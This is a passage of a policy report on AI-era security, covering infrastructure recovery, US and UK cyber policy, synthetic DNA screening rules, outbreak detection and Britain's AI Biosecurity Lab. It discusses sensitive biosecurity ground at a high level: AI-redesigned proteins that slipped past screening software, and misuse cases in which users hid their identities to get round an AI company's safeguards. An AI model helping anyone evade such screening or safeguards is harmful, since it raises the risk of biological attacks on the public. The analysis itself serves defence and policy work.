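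Recovery takes longer than most plans allow. If an attack wipes 5,000 computers and ten technicians can each rebuild 20 a day, the work takes 25 days. If the technicians know which 200 machines the emergency service needs, they can have those ready on the first day. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers after the NotPetya attack in 2017. A company can protect its essential network data from such an attack by keeping a copy offline. Maersk recovered its data only because a power cut had taken a server in Ghana offline before the malware could reach it.

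### Britain and the United States

Britain relies heavily on persuading companies to meet a minimum standard. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* describes a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, announced in April 2026. Companies that sign it make their boards responsible for security, join a free NCSC warning service, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. Ministers wrote to more than 180 leading businesses and promised £90m to strengthen smaller ones.

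The supply-chain requirement is the strongest part of the pledge, because a large company can reach hundreds of small suppliers that would ignore a minister's letter. But a certificate for basic protections is only weak evidence that a supplier could keep working during an attack.

Legislation can bind companies that won't volunteer. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended regulation to data centres and to firms that manage other organisations' computers. It required an initial report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. Those reports go to regulators, so they wouldn't meet the Estonian proposal for telling the public. The bill also let ministers direct regulated organisations to act when national security is at risk, which is closer to the Estonian power to suspend a service.

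*UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a minister saying that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Raieste and colleagues are similarly concerned that foreign suppliers could withdraw a service or raise its price during a crisis. But £130m is a small budget for building national alternatives to American AI models, so Britain will probably also need contracts that secure its access to the American ones.

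In the United States, the main problem has been capacity. CISA lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, during 2025, and the administration proposed cutting its 2026 budget by nearly $500m. In late November 2026, the White House changed course. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report, says that CISA is now exempt from hiring limits, has added more than 200 people in essential roles and expects to add over 400 more. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026), however, describes the 200 as planned hires. Even if all 600 join, they would replace only about 60% of the staff who left, and they would need time to get to know the operators they are supposed to help.

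Leadership is also unsettled. President Trump removed the National Cyber Director in November and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to the post. Until the Senate confirms her, Jay Clayton is doing the job while serving as Director of National Intelligence and chairing the administration's Super Intelligence Force. The White House is moving its cyber teams under two security councils but has not said when it will finish. CISA's CI Fortify programme is meant to help infrastructure operators keep essential services running during a major disruption.

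Newsweek drew attention in November to American plans for a "black" cyberattack, the most severe level on a colour scale that President Obama introduced in 2016. Associated Press' *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016) reported that level five, black, means an "imminent threat" to critical infrastructure, government stability or American lives, and that a high-level federal response begins at level three, orange. According to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, which summarised Newsweek's story, the scale is part of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016. CISA published a draft update of the plan in December 2024 and took comments until the following February.

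The plan sets out how federal agencies would coordinate. Coordination matters because CISA warned in 2022 that confusion and communication failures could fill the first two days after an attack, but the plan can't by itself keep a hospital supplied with water. A federal advisory council concluded in 2018 that a major power failure could also disrupt water, telephones, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare, so local operators would need fallbacks that work while several other services are down.

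### AI as part of the infrastructure

Operators are also putting AI into the systems they have to protect. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that this makes AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Electricity companies increasingly use AI to manage the grid, while AI needs electricity, water and communications to run. For example, a grid operator might rely on a remote AI service to restore power after a failure. If the failure also cut off the data centre, the operator would lose the service when it was needed.

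Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some staff gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting equipment to the internet, which created security problems they still have. The comparison is a persuasive argument for acting early, because keeping a manual control costs less than reinstalling one after the people who knew how to use it have retired. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests to find out whether a failure in one part of the AI infrastructure would spread to others.

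Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems that handle ordinary uncertainty well can struggle when failures spread in ways their training didn't prepare them for. They propose limiting what AI can do on its own based on how complex and risky the task is and how bad a mistake would be. An operator could let AI schedule maintenance, for example, but require a person to approve any action that cuts off a district's power. That person would still need enough practice to recognise a bad recommendation.

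### Whether governments need a new doctrine

Many officials think that governments mostly need to get organisations to do familiar things properly. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges leaders to assess their risk, give security staff authority and money, and stay involved as the threat changes. It asks organisations to:

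- disconnect systems that don't need to be online
- install fixes faster
- deal with unsupported equipment
- restrict who can reach critical systems
- rehearse for a break-in

The agencies acknowledge that these actions "are not new", but say they are now more urgent because they expect AI to transform attack and defence within months. CyberScoop notes that the statement cites no secret intelligence for this timetable. AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, which is some evidence that the agencies were right about the pace. But the statement sets no deadlines or penalties, so a company that has put off replacing old equipment for ten years may well delay again.

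The American outages of late 2026 also support the case for basic precautions. When a nationwide halt to air traffic left people sleeping in airports, the public worried about cyberattacks, but MeriTalk reports that the transportation secretary blamed a badly configured router. A tested fallback would help passengers whatever the cause. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, called for "basic blocking and tackling" at the same event where a congressional aide described the outages.

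The case for a new approach rests on the speed of attacks and on companies' dependence on shared suppliers. Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, told companies in April that basic cyber hygiene was the minimum, but Computer Weekly reports that he thought critical infrastructure needed a "fundamentally different approach". If attackers can strike many organisations at once, each company's sensible plan may rely on the same few contractors and spare parts, a problem that no single company can see or fix.

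Most of the Estonian doctrine consists of basic security measures backed by law, such as audits, backups, separate networks and rehearsals, all of which predate AI. For most organisations, these measures are still the best use of additional money. The less familiar parts are the short legal list of functions that take priority, the advance permission to act, and the regulator's power to suspend an unsafe service. Governments need these because a company can improve its own backups, but it can't decide which town gets the last generator or give an official the right to disconnect its supplier.

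## Controlling who can obtain synthetic DNA

Someone planning a biological attack may also depend on suppliers. A design can't cause harm until someone makes it, and laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. Christine Wormuth, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, calls this the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". Synthesis screening means checking DNA orders and the customers who place them for signs of danger.

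Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the design came from a chatbot, a biological AI tool or a textbook. It still applies when someone has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. But it only helps if the attacker has to buy DNA and the seller checks the order.

### The two checks

The seller's software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes one such program, the Common Mechanism, which combines several methods to find "sequences of concern" and work out which regulated organisms they most resemble. A match doesn't prove that a sequence is dangerous, because harmful organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 US framework therefore made an exception for sequences also found in unregulated organisms, according to the Johns Hopkins Center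 for Health Security. The framework also let sellers exempt sequences with no known risk.

The *SynNA Companion Guide*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), advises sellers to verify the legitimacy of customers who order a sequence of concern or buy certain desktop machines for making DNA.

Jason Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when an order is flagged at companies like his, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppose a hospital researcher orders a gene from a regulated virus. The seller finds her published vaccine research, confirms the project with her employer and ships the order. If a buyer with no laboratory orders the same gene and can't explain why, the seller refuses and reports the order.

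Screening DNA orders is expensive. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, quoted Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that DNA keeps getting cheaper while the cost of screening stays about the same. Software can handle most orders, but a near-match takes up a well-paid employee's time. A screening cost of $5 an order, for example, would add 5% to the price of a $100 order but 25% to that of a $20 one.

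### Two decades of voluntary screening

In 2006, a newspaper placed a test order that exposed the lack of checks on DNA orders. Three years later, companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* in The Scientist. Its members agreed on a common procedure for screening sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. *Protecting DNA Data Storage Biosecurity for an Abiological Application* (Diggans, 2025) reports that the consortium had 40 members from 10 countries by 2025.

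Gammack calls this "largely an honor system". A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster, as Rogue Scholar's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) explains in its summary of a paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian. This is why some DNA companies want the government to regulate them. Their argument may still be right even though they would benefit commercially if their rivals had to pay for screening too.

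In April 2024, the White House set out rules requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Suppliers largely certified their own compliance. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace these rules.

### The American policy of November 2026

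The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy binds everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

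To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. It must use a screener that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the screening | Largely the suppliers themselves | NIST, which verifies and tests it |
| What suppliers must screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
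| Desktop synthesisers | Rules on who could buy one | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Desktop synthesisers need separate rules because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers*, a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, warns that new technology could make these machines much more capable and easier to obtain. It suggests using cryptography to screen the machines' synthesis jobs centrally and securely.

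NIST will write the screening standards and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their staff buy DNA.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives a phase-in period of 340 days, ending about 11 October 2027.

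### Gaps in the policy

The most serious gap is that the policy doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. An attacker without a federal grant can legally buy from a supplier outside the scheme. NTI notes that the policy "encourages" suppliers to screen all orders but has no way to enforce this.

Existing desktop machines are another gap. Gronvall told *Science* that the policy covers only new machines and encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, earlier guidance told manufacturers to sell the special chemicals for their machines only to legitimate users, even if nobody had checked those users when they got the machine. This could make an old machine hard to use for anyone who can't get the chemicals elsewhere.

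Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves shorter pieces unchecked. Gronvall adds that researchers can alter organisms in many ways without making DNA from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The policy gives NIST a great deal to do in less than a year, but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University says that funding is uncertain. If NIST falls behind in verifying screeners, the government will have to delay the rules or leave researchers with too few suppliers.

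Still, Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, and Esvelt agrees that the policy will make misuse harder. The best reason to think so is that the policy gives some suppliers a commercial incentive to screen. Gronvall argued in 2019 that tying federal money to screening would turn it from a burden into an advantage. A supplier that wants university customers now has to build a verified system, and may find it simpler to use that system for all its customers. Suppliers that sell only to private customers lack this incentive, so the policy is likely to shrink the unscreened part of the market without eliminating it.

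### Extending the duty in the United States and abroad

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, whoever the buyer is. It would also create a facility at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing powers.

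ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes a narrower House bill from representatives Pfluger and Houlahan. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in the term that starts in January 2027. A law would be harder for a future president to undo than the current policy. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar rules for that state, but Gammack warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws.

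Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, along with record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The requirement would place little burden on AI companies, since DNA companies would do the screening, but DNA companies are asking for it too.

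Other countries have moved at different speeds. *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape* (Peresson, 2025) lists voluntary British screening guidance from 2024, New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill and the EU's planned Biotech Act. Diggans reported in 2025 that the EU was considering screening requirements, and the European Commission included them in the Act it proposed that December. An international standard for DNA synthesis, ISO 20688-2, has a section on biosecurity, but Peresson notes that the standard's uptake varies.

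American rules may have more influence abroad than any of these. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers could adopt screening without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. This seems plausible for companies that sell to American universities, but much less so for those that sell mainly in their own countries.

China matters most here because it has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to a ChinaTalk article. The article recommends adding DNA synthesis screening to the US–China talks on AI because screening is fairly easy to verify and neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

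### From resemblance to function

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known threats. Gammack warns that AI can now redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that screening programs failed to flag many of the new versions. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix. The updated programs caught nearly all of the versions judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not show whether any of them would have been harmful.

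A repair of this kind helps with redesigned versions of known threats, but it may not help with threats that have no known relative. Specialists therefore want software that predicts what a sequence would do, not just which known sequence it most resembles. Such software would estimate, for example, whether a protein is likely to act as a toxin, even if it looks unlike any toxin in the database.

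It is hard to screen DNA orders by predicting whether the proteins they encode are dangerous. Scientists don't know what many natural proteins do, and testing a prediction that a protein is dangerous could mean making the protein. Researchers who design new medicines also order unfamiliar sequences, so an overcautious screening program would keep delaying their work.

American rules were moving in this direction before the technology was ready. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were to start screening for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity on 13 October 2026, including those from unregulated organisms. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued the promised guidance. The November policy makes NIST responsible for defining sequences of concern, so each supplier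 should at least not have to write its own definition.

The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If independent tests support the claim, the model could be useful for desktop DNA synthesisers that work offline.

### What Sentinel Bio's 2030 goals would achieve

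Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on biosecurity, has proposed four goals for 2030, first set out in IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* in June 2026:

- More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop machines screen both orders and customers.
- An attacker can't easily find out which providers might let a dangerous order through.
- Legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and easily.
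- In realistic red-team tests, 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern.

It is unclear whether the 90% in the last goal refers to all providers or only those that screen. If it refers only to those that screen, and exactly 80% of providers do, a randomly chosen provider would have a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of catching a dangerous order, though attackers need not choose at random.

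| How the buyer chooses a provider | Chance that the provider catches the order |
|---|---|
| At random | 72% |
| By guessing which firms don't screen, and being right half the time | 45% |
| By knowing which firms don't screen | 0% |

Keeping attackers uncertain is therefore as important as the two percentages. Raising coverage from 80% to 95% would increase the figure for a random buyer to about 86%, but would make no difference to a buyer who knows one of the firms still not covered.

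The American policy's requirement to report flagged orders could add more protection than a small improvement in screening software. If someone places dangerous orders with three random providers, and the three results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one order gets through but a 98% chance that at least one is caught. A provider that reports the order it catches, rather than just refusing it and leaving the buyer free to try elsewhere, gives the police a chance to act before another order arrives.

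Meeting the goals also depends on Chinese providers. If none of them screened, coverage could reach only 66%, even if every other provider in the world did. Getting above 80% would require more than two-fifths of Chinese providers to screen as well.

Sentinel Bio's staff are less confident than the goals might suggest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcome the American policy but warn that, because of technical advances, screening only gene-length orders is no longer adequate. They also think AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless companies improve them. They are working on ways to screen shorter pieces, but know of nobody working full time on securing desktop machines. They accept that screening could become less reliable than they had hoped, and are starting a programme on other control points, such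 as contract laboratories and automated labs.

### Testing the screeners

Testers can check screening software without making any DNA. They give it a set of dangerous and harmless sequences and count how many dangerous ones it misses and how many harmless ones it flags. The industry consortium has a working group on such test sets.

Staff may ignore warnings from even good screening software, so a red team also needs to test the supplier. After getting legal permission and an agreement that nobody will ship anything dangerous, the team places an order and records whether the software flags it, whether anyone investigates the customer, and whether a report reaches the authorities. NIST's new role includes red-teaming screeners and suppliers.

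A handful of test orders can't establish that a supplier is reliable. If a supplier catches all 20 dangerous orders in a test, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 84%, by the Wilson method. It would have to catch 35 out of 35 to raise that lower limit to 90%. Testing hundreds of suppliers this way would require thousands of orders, each taking staff time at both NIST and the supplier.

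Publishing the results would help honest customers choose a supplier and put pressure on careless suppliers, but it would also help attackers find them. NIST could give each supplier its detailed results privately and publish only overall figures. But federally funded researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone else who learns this can look for a supplier that isn't. Uncertified suppliers may still screen, so attackers couldn't be sure of avoiding it, but only a duty on all suppliers to screen would remove the legal option of buying from one that doesn't.

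## Detecting and containing an outbreak

Even good DNA screening will miss some dangerous orders, and outbreaks also start naturally or by accident. When one begins, health authorities have to detect it, identify the agent, trace its source, slow its spread, protect essential workers, and produce tests, treatments and vaccines. They usually have to start before anyone knows the cause.

| Task | What AI might change for an attacker | What AI might change for defenders |
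|---|---|---|
| Notice the outbreak | Tests for known agents might miss a redesigned one | Software can pick out unusual patterns in hospital and sequencing data |
| Identify the agent | An unfamiliar genome tells specialists less | Models can predict some of an agent's properties from its genome |
| Find its origin | A new design might lack the traces of known laboratory methods | Software can look for signs of engineering |
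| Slow its spread | Convincing false rumours could undermine official advice | Better forecasts could help officials target restrictions |
| Protect essential workers | Very little, since a mask works the same way against any airborne agent | Very little beyond planning stocks and deliveries |
| Produce tests, treatments and vaccines | New designs might escape existing vaccines | Scientists can design candidates faster, but still have to test and manufacture them |

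Most of the ways attackers might use AI are still conjecture, but defenders already use some of the tools that could help them. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), for example, has software that predicts the risk of bird flu strains jumping to people.

### Why a few days matter

Suppose infections double every three days and reach 16,000 before the response begins. If the response began twelve days sooner, which is four doublings earlier, there would be only 1,000. Contact tracers might cope with 1,000 cases but would have little chance with 16,000. If infections doubled every six days instead, responding twelve days sooner would cut the number at the start of the response to a quarter rather than a sixteenth.

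A vaccine can't be the first line of defence against a fast-spreading outbreak. Britain supports the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, which in theory would turn one infection into more than eight billion. A real outbreak would slow as it ran out of people to infect, but the vaccine would still arrive too late for most people. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, infections would double only five times, and 1,000 would become 32,000.

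### Looking for unknown agents

An ordinary laboratory test checks for a particular pathogen, so somebody has to suspect that pathogen first. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find an agent that nobody suspected, including an engineered one. Analysts then have to separate that agent from many harmless microbes.

The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published in July, reports that eighteen NHS sites are setting up metagenomic testing for patients with severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. Eight large hospitals also send data to a national system. Between October 2025 and March 2026, that system received about 900 samples and detected suspected disease-causing microbes in more than 90% of them. These results are encouraging for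 everyday diagnosis, but they don't show how reliably the system would recognise a new pathogen.

Wastewater contains traces from people who never see a doctor. UKHSA has built a system for collecting and analysing it at 31 sites. But the work so far has supported tests for 12 priority pathogens, and these tests would miss an unknown agent. Over the next year, the government plans to pilot wider sampling of sewage from towns, transport and hospitals, and to sample the air in busy places. Its report gives no running cost for either programme, so the cost of national coverage is hard to judge.

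The share of patients the sites see may matter as much as the speed of diagnosis. Suppose one infected person in 100 needs hospital treatment, and the 18 sites see a tenth of those patients. On average, about 1,000 people will have caught the disease by the time it infects someone who will go to one of the sites. If that person arrives nine days later, and infections double every three days, there will be about 8,000 infections by then. The seven-hour diagnosis saves roughly two days. Expanding from 18 sites to the planned 30 would save about two more days, if the new sites see similar numbers of patients.

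A warning also has to reach the people who can act on it. Fourteen British departments and agencies use the Biothreats Radar, which combines government data with public information about outbreaks. They used it in 2026 during a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. The government also tested it in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, which involved thousands of people and an invented virus. The organisers kept the details secret so that participants would react as they might in a real crisis. The government plans to publish the findings this winter.

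### Finding the origin

Investigators need to know whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, partly because an attacker could strike again. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* notes that nuclear deterrence depends on quickly identifying the attacker, which is harder after a biological attack. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a widespread expectation that attackers would use biological weapons covertly. It also suggests that AI could help with both detection and attribution.

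Past investigations have been slow. The FBI took more than eight years to close its inquiry into the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in February 2024, and well over a year passed before Britain and four European allies concluded that Russia had poisoned him with the toxin epibatidine.

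Britain has commissioned £1.5m of research into microbial forensics, the use of biological evidence to trace an organism's source. The work has improved investigators' ability to tell whether someone grew an organism in a laboratory. A national group of laboratories now shares its first forensic tool and hopes to declare an initial operating capability in 2027.

Even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms if officials applied it to every outbreak. Suppose it recognises 95% of engineered organisms and wrongly flags 1% of natural ones. If one outbreak in 1,000 involves an engineered organism, only about 9% of flagged outbreaks would involve one, and some of those could be laboratory accidents. A positive result would therefore justify an investigation, but it would be a very poor reason to retaliate.

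In August 2026, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center led by former White House homeland security adviser Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, proposed a permanent American attribution service. It would build on FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering. The service would keep a reference library of the traces left by laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, and add tools for recognising organisms designed largely by AI. The library would help most with known laboratories. Traces from an attacker working elsewhere might not match anything in it, so investigators would still need informants, purchase records and ordinary police work.

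### Preparing between outbreaks

The Harvard report mainly argues that a country can deter biological attacks by making them less likely to achieve anything. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report from the same month that also treats public health preparedness as deterrence. This could work against a government that wants a military advantage, but it is less likely to deter someone who simply wants to kill people. Good preparation would still reduce deaths in that case.

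The Belfer Center recommends a national monitoring system with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects a threat. A trust fund would pay for it over several years and release emergency money automatically when an agreed trigger was met. This addresses governments' tendency to pay for surveillance during a crisis and lose interest afterwards.

The report calls its approach to readiness a "warm start". A reserve of private companies would agree in advance to provide laboratories, computing and manufacturing in an emergency, much as American airlines commit aircraft to the military. Major hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready for clinical trials. AI can't remove the need for those trials, which can be large. A trial of an experimental H5N1 bird flu vaccine that began in April 2026 will involve about 4,000 volunteers in Britain and the United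 States. Signing up hospitals beforehand would at least save the weeks otherwise spent negotiating contracts.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will first work on early detection and on developing vaccines and treatments faster. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent non-profit that will work with UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The government is providing £100m. OpenAI will add £100m in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in credits, access and technical support.

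Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that a separate £65m is for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. Reid mentions only the countermeasures, so it isn't clear how much will go to surveillance. The £65m and the £100m for the lab make up the £165m National AI Biosecurity Initiative.

These are small amounts next to Britain's existing plans:

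| Programme | Money | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Network of National Biosecurity Centres | Over £1.83bn | First facilities at Weybridge from 2027, with the full centre there by 2034 |
| Pandemic Preparedness Strategy | About £1bn | Published in March 2026, with goals for 2030 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m of public money, plus up to £200m in company credits, access and support | Announced in October 2026 |
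| Surveillance and countermeasures | £65m | Announced in October 2026 |

The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a network linking the same three agencies that will work with the new AI lab. These agencies already have specialist laboratories and experience of real outbreaks. The AI lab could add better software fairly quickly, whereas the Weybridge centre won't be complete for another eight years. But software that detects an outbreak sooner is useful only if the agencies have enough staff and laboratory space to respond.

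Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the announcement of the lab named no director, site or start date and gave no indication of how long the £100m must last. The government has also yet to announce the members of the lab's scientific advisory committee.

The most obvious concern is that the lab relies on companies whose own models may raise the risk. The companies contribute credits for their models rather than cash, which ties the lab to their products. If the lab builds its detection system around one model, it will have trouble switching when the credits run out or the supplier changes its terms. Its scientists may also hesitate to criticise a company that provides their main tools.

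The lab has good reasons to accept the offer. Developers restrict their strongest biological models, so money alone might not buy access to them. The conflict of interest is also less direct than it would be for a body that decides whether those models are safe to release, because the lab's first two tasks are defensive. If the lab also works on preventing AI-assisted weapons, as Hindustan Times reports, it should be free to publish findings that embarrass its suppliers. It should also make sure essential systems can run on more than one company's models.

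### Agreeing when to act

Officials can waste the time gained by early detection arguing over whether there is an emergency. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, recalls learning in 2023 that H5N1 had killed a girl in a Cambodian village and infected her father. The national security adviser asked whether to tell President Biden immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Records from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

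A health ministry could set similar rules for its sequencing programme. One rule might be to start contact tracing and release masks to medical staff on the day that sequencing finds the same unknown agent in unrelated patients at two hospitals. If infections double every three days, they would quadruple during a six-day argument over what to do.

Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI, and criticises the voluntary White House accord that technology companies have signed for leaving them to decide when a risk is serious enough to act. He proposes three triggers:

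| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent red teams test models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools get watermarking and tracing |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of desktop synthesisers |

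The principle is good, but some of these actions would have to come before their triggers. Without tracing, a DNA supplier might not know that AI had designed a sequence. Without independent testing, the public would depend on developers to report that a novice had solved an expert's problem.

The last trigger also needs a numerical threshold. A government could use the 25% success rate for novices with AI that Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to consider. Waiting for proof would delay the response, since a laboratory trial can take more than a year and expanding screening takes even longer.

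### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who criticised gaps in the American DNA screening policy, thinks that governments rely too heavily on vaccines. Vaccines prepare the immune system for particular features of a pathogen, and in September 2026 he argued that they would reliably fail against an adversary who could produce many different designs, even if each design had only a small chance of working. He acknowledged that AI models can't yet do this, but said that a language model had already described a kind of biological weapon he had not known was possible. Esvelt sensibly gave no details, so outsiders can't judge how serious that discovery was.

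The argument depends on whether the designs would fail independently. If each of 1,000 designs had an independent 0.1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one worked. But the designs would probably share the model's mistakes. If there were a 90% chance that the model misunderstood the biology so badly that none of its designs could work, that chance would fall to about 6%. An attacker would also have to make the designs, and most groups couldn't make nearly that many. Still, 6% would be alarmingly high for an event that could kill millions of people.

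Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, add that AI could improve an attacker's abilities much faster than a country can build physical defences. This is why Esvelt and others want governments to invest early in protective masks and clean indoor air, which don't depend on recognising the pathogen.

If each person infected in an airborne outbreak infects three others, a country has to prevent more than two-thirds of those infections to make the outbreak shrink. If masks prevented half of them, each person would still infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing. If cleaner air then prevented half of the remaining infections, each person would infect 0.75 others and the outbreak would shrink. Real results would be worse, because people take off masks at home and many buildings would lack good filters. These measures would also do little against a disease that spreads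 through food or insects.

Protecting essential workers is easier than protecting everyone. If five million essential workers each needed two disposable masks a day for 180 days, a country would have to store or make 1.8 billion masks. Reusable masks at £30 each would cost £150m and wouldn't need daily deliveries, although workers would need masks that fit and spare filters. Britain is replenishing its stocks of protective equipment, but its £2m competition for new biosecurity technology has to cover detection and medicine as well as protective systems.

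Several biologists think people are exaggerating the danger. *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay by the virologist Wain-Hobson, includes some of their comments, though he opposes risky virus research and disagrees with them. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said he had seen nothing in Anthropic's misuse cases that scientists couldn't have done without AI. Kristian Andersen called the research "just basic research". Another objection in the essay is that a company could stop legitimate work because its staff wrongly consider it dangerous.

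These are good reasons not to treat the five cases as evidence of weapons programmes. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, similarly said that investigators would need to know about a researcher's publications, institution and funding before making that judgement. Wain-Hobson replies that the users had tried to hide their identities and get around safeguards, which is suspicious but doesn't settle what they intended. None of this rules out a future catastrophe. Eloit himself said that AI puts the methods within reach of more people and that the risk that it will find new ways to make pathogens more harmful is "very real".

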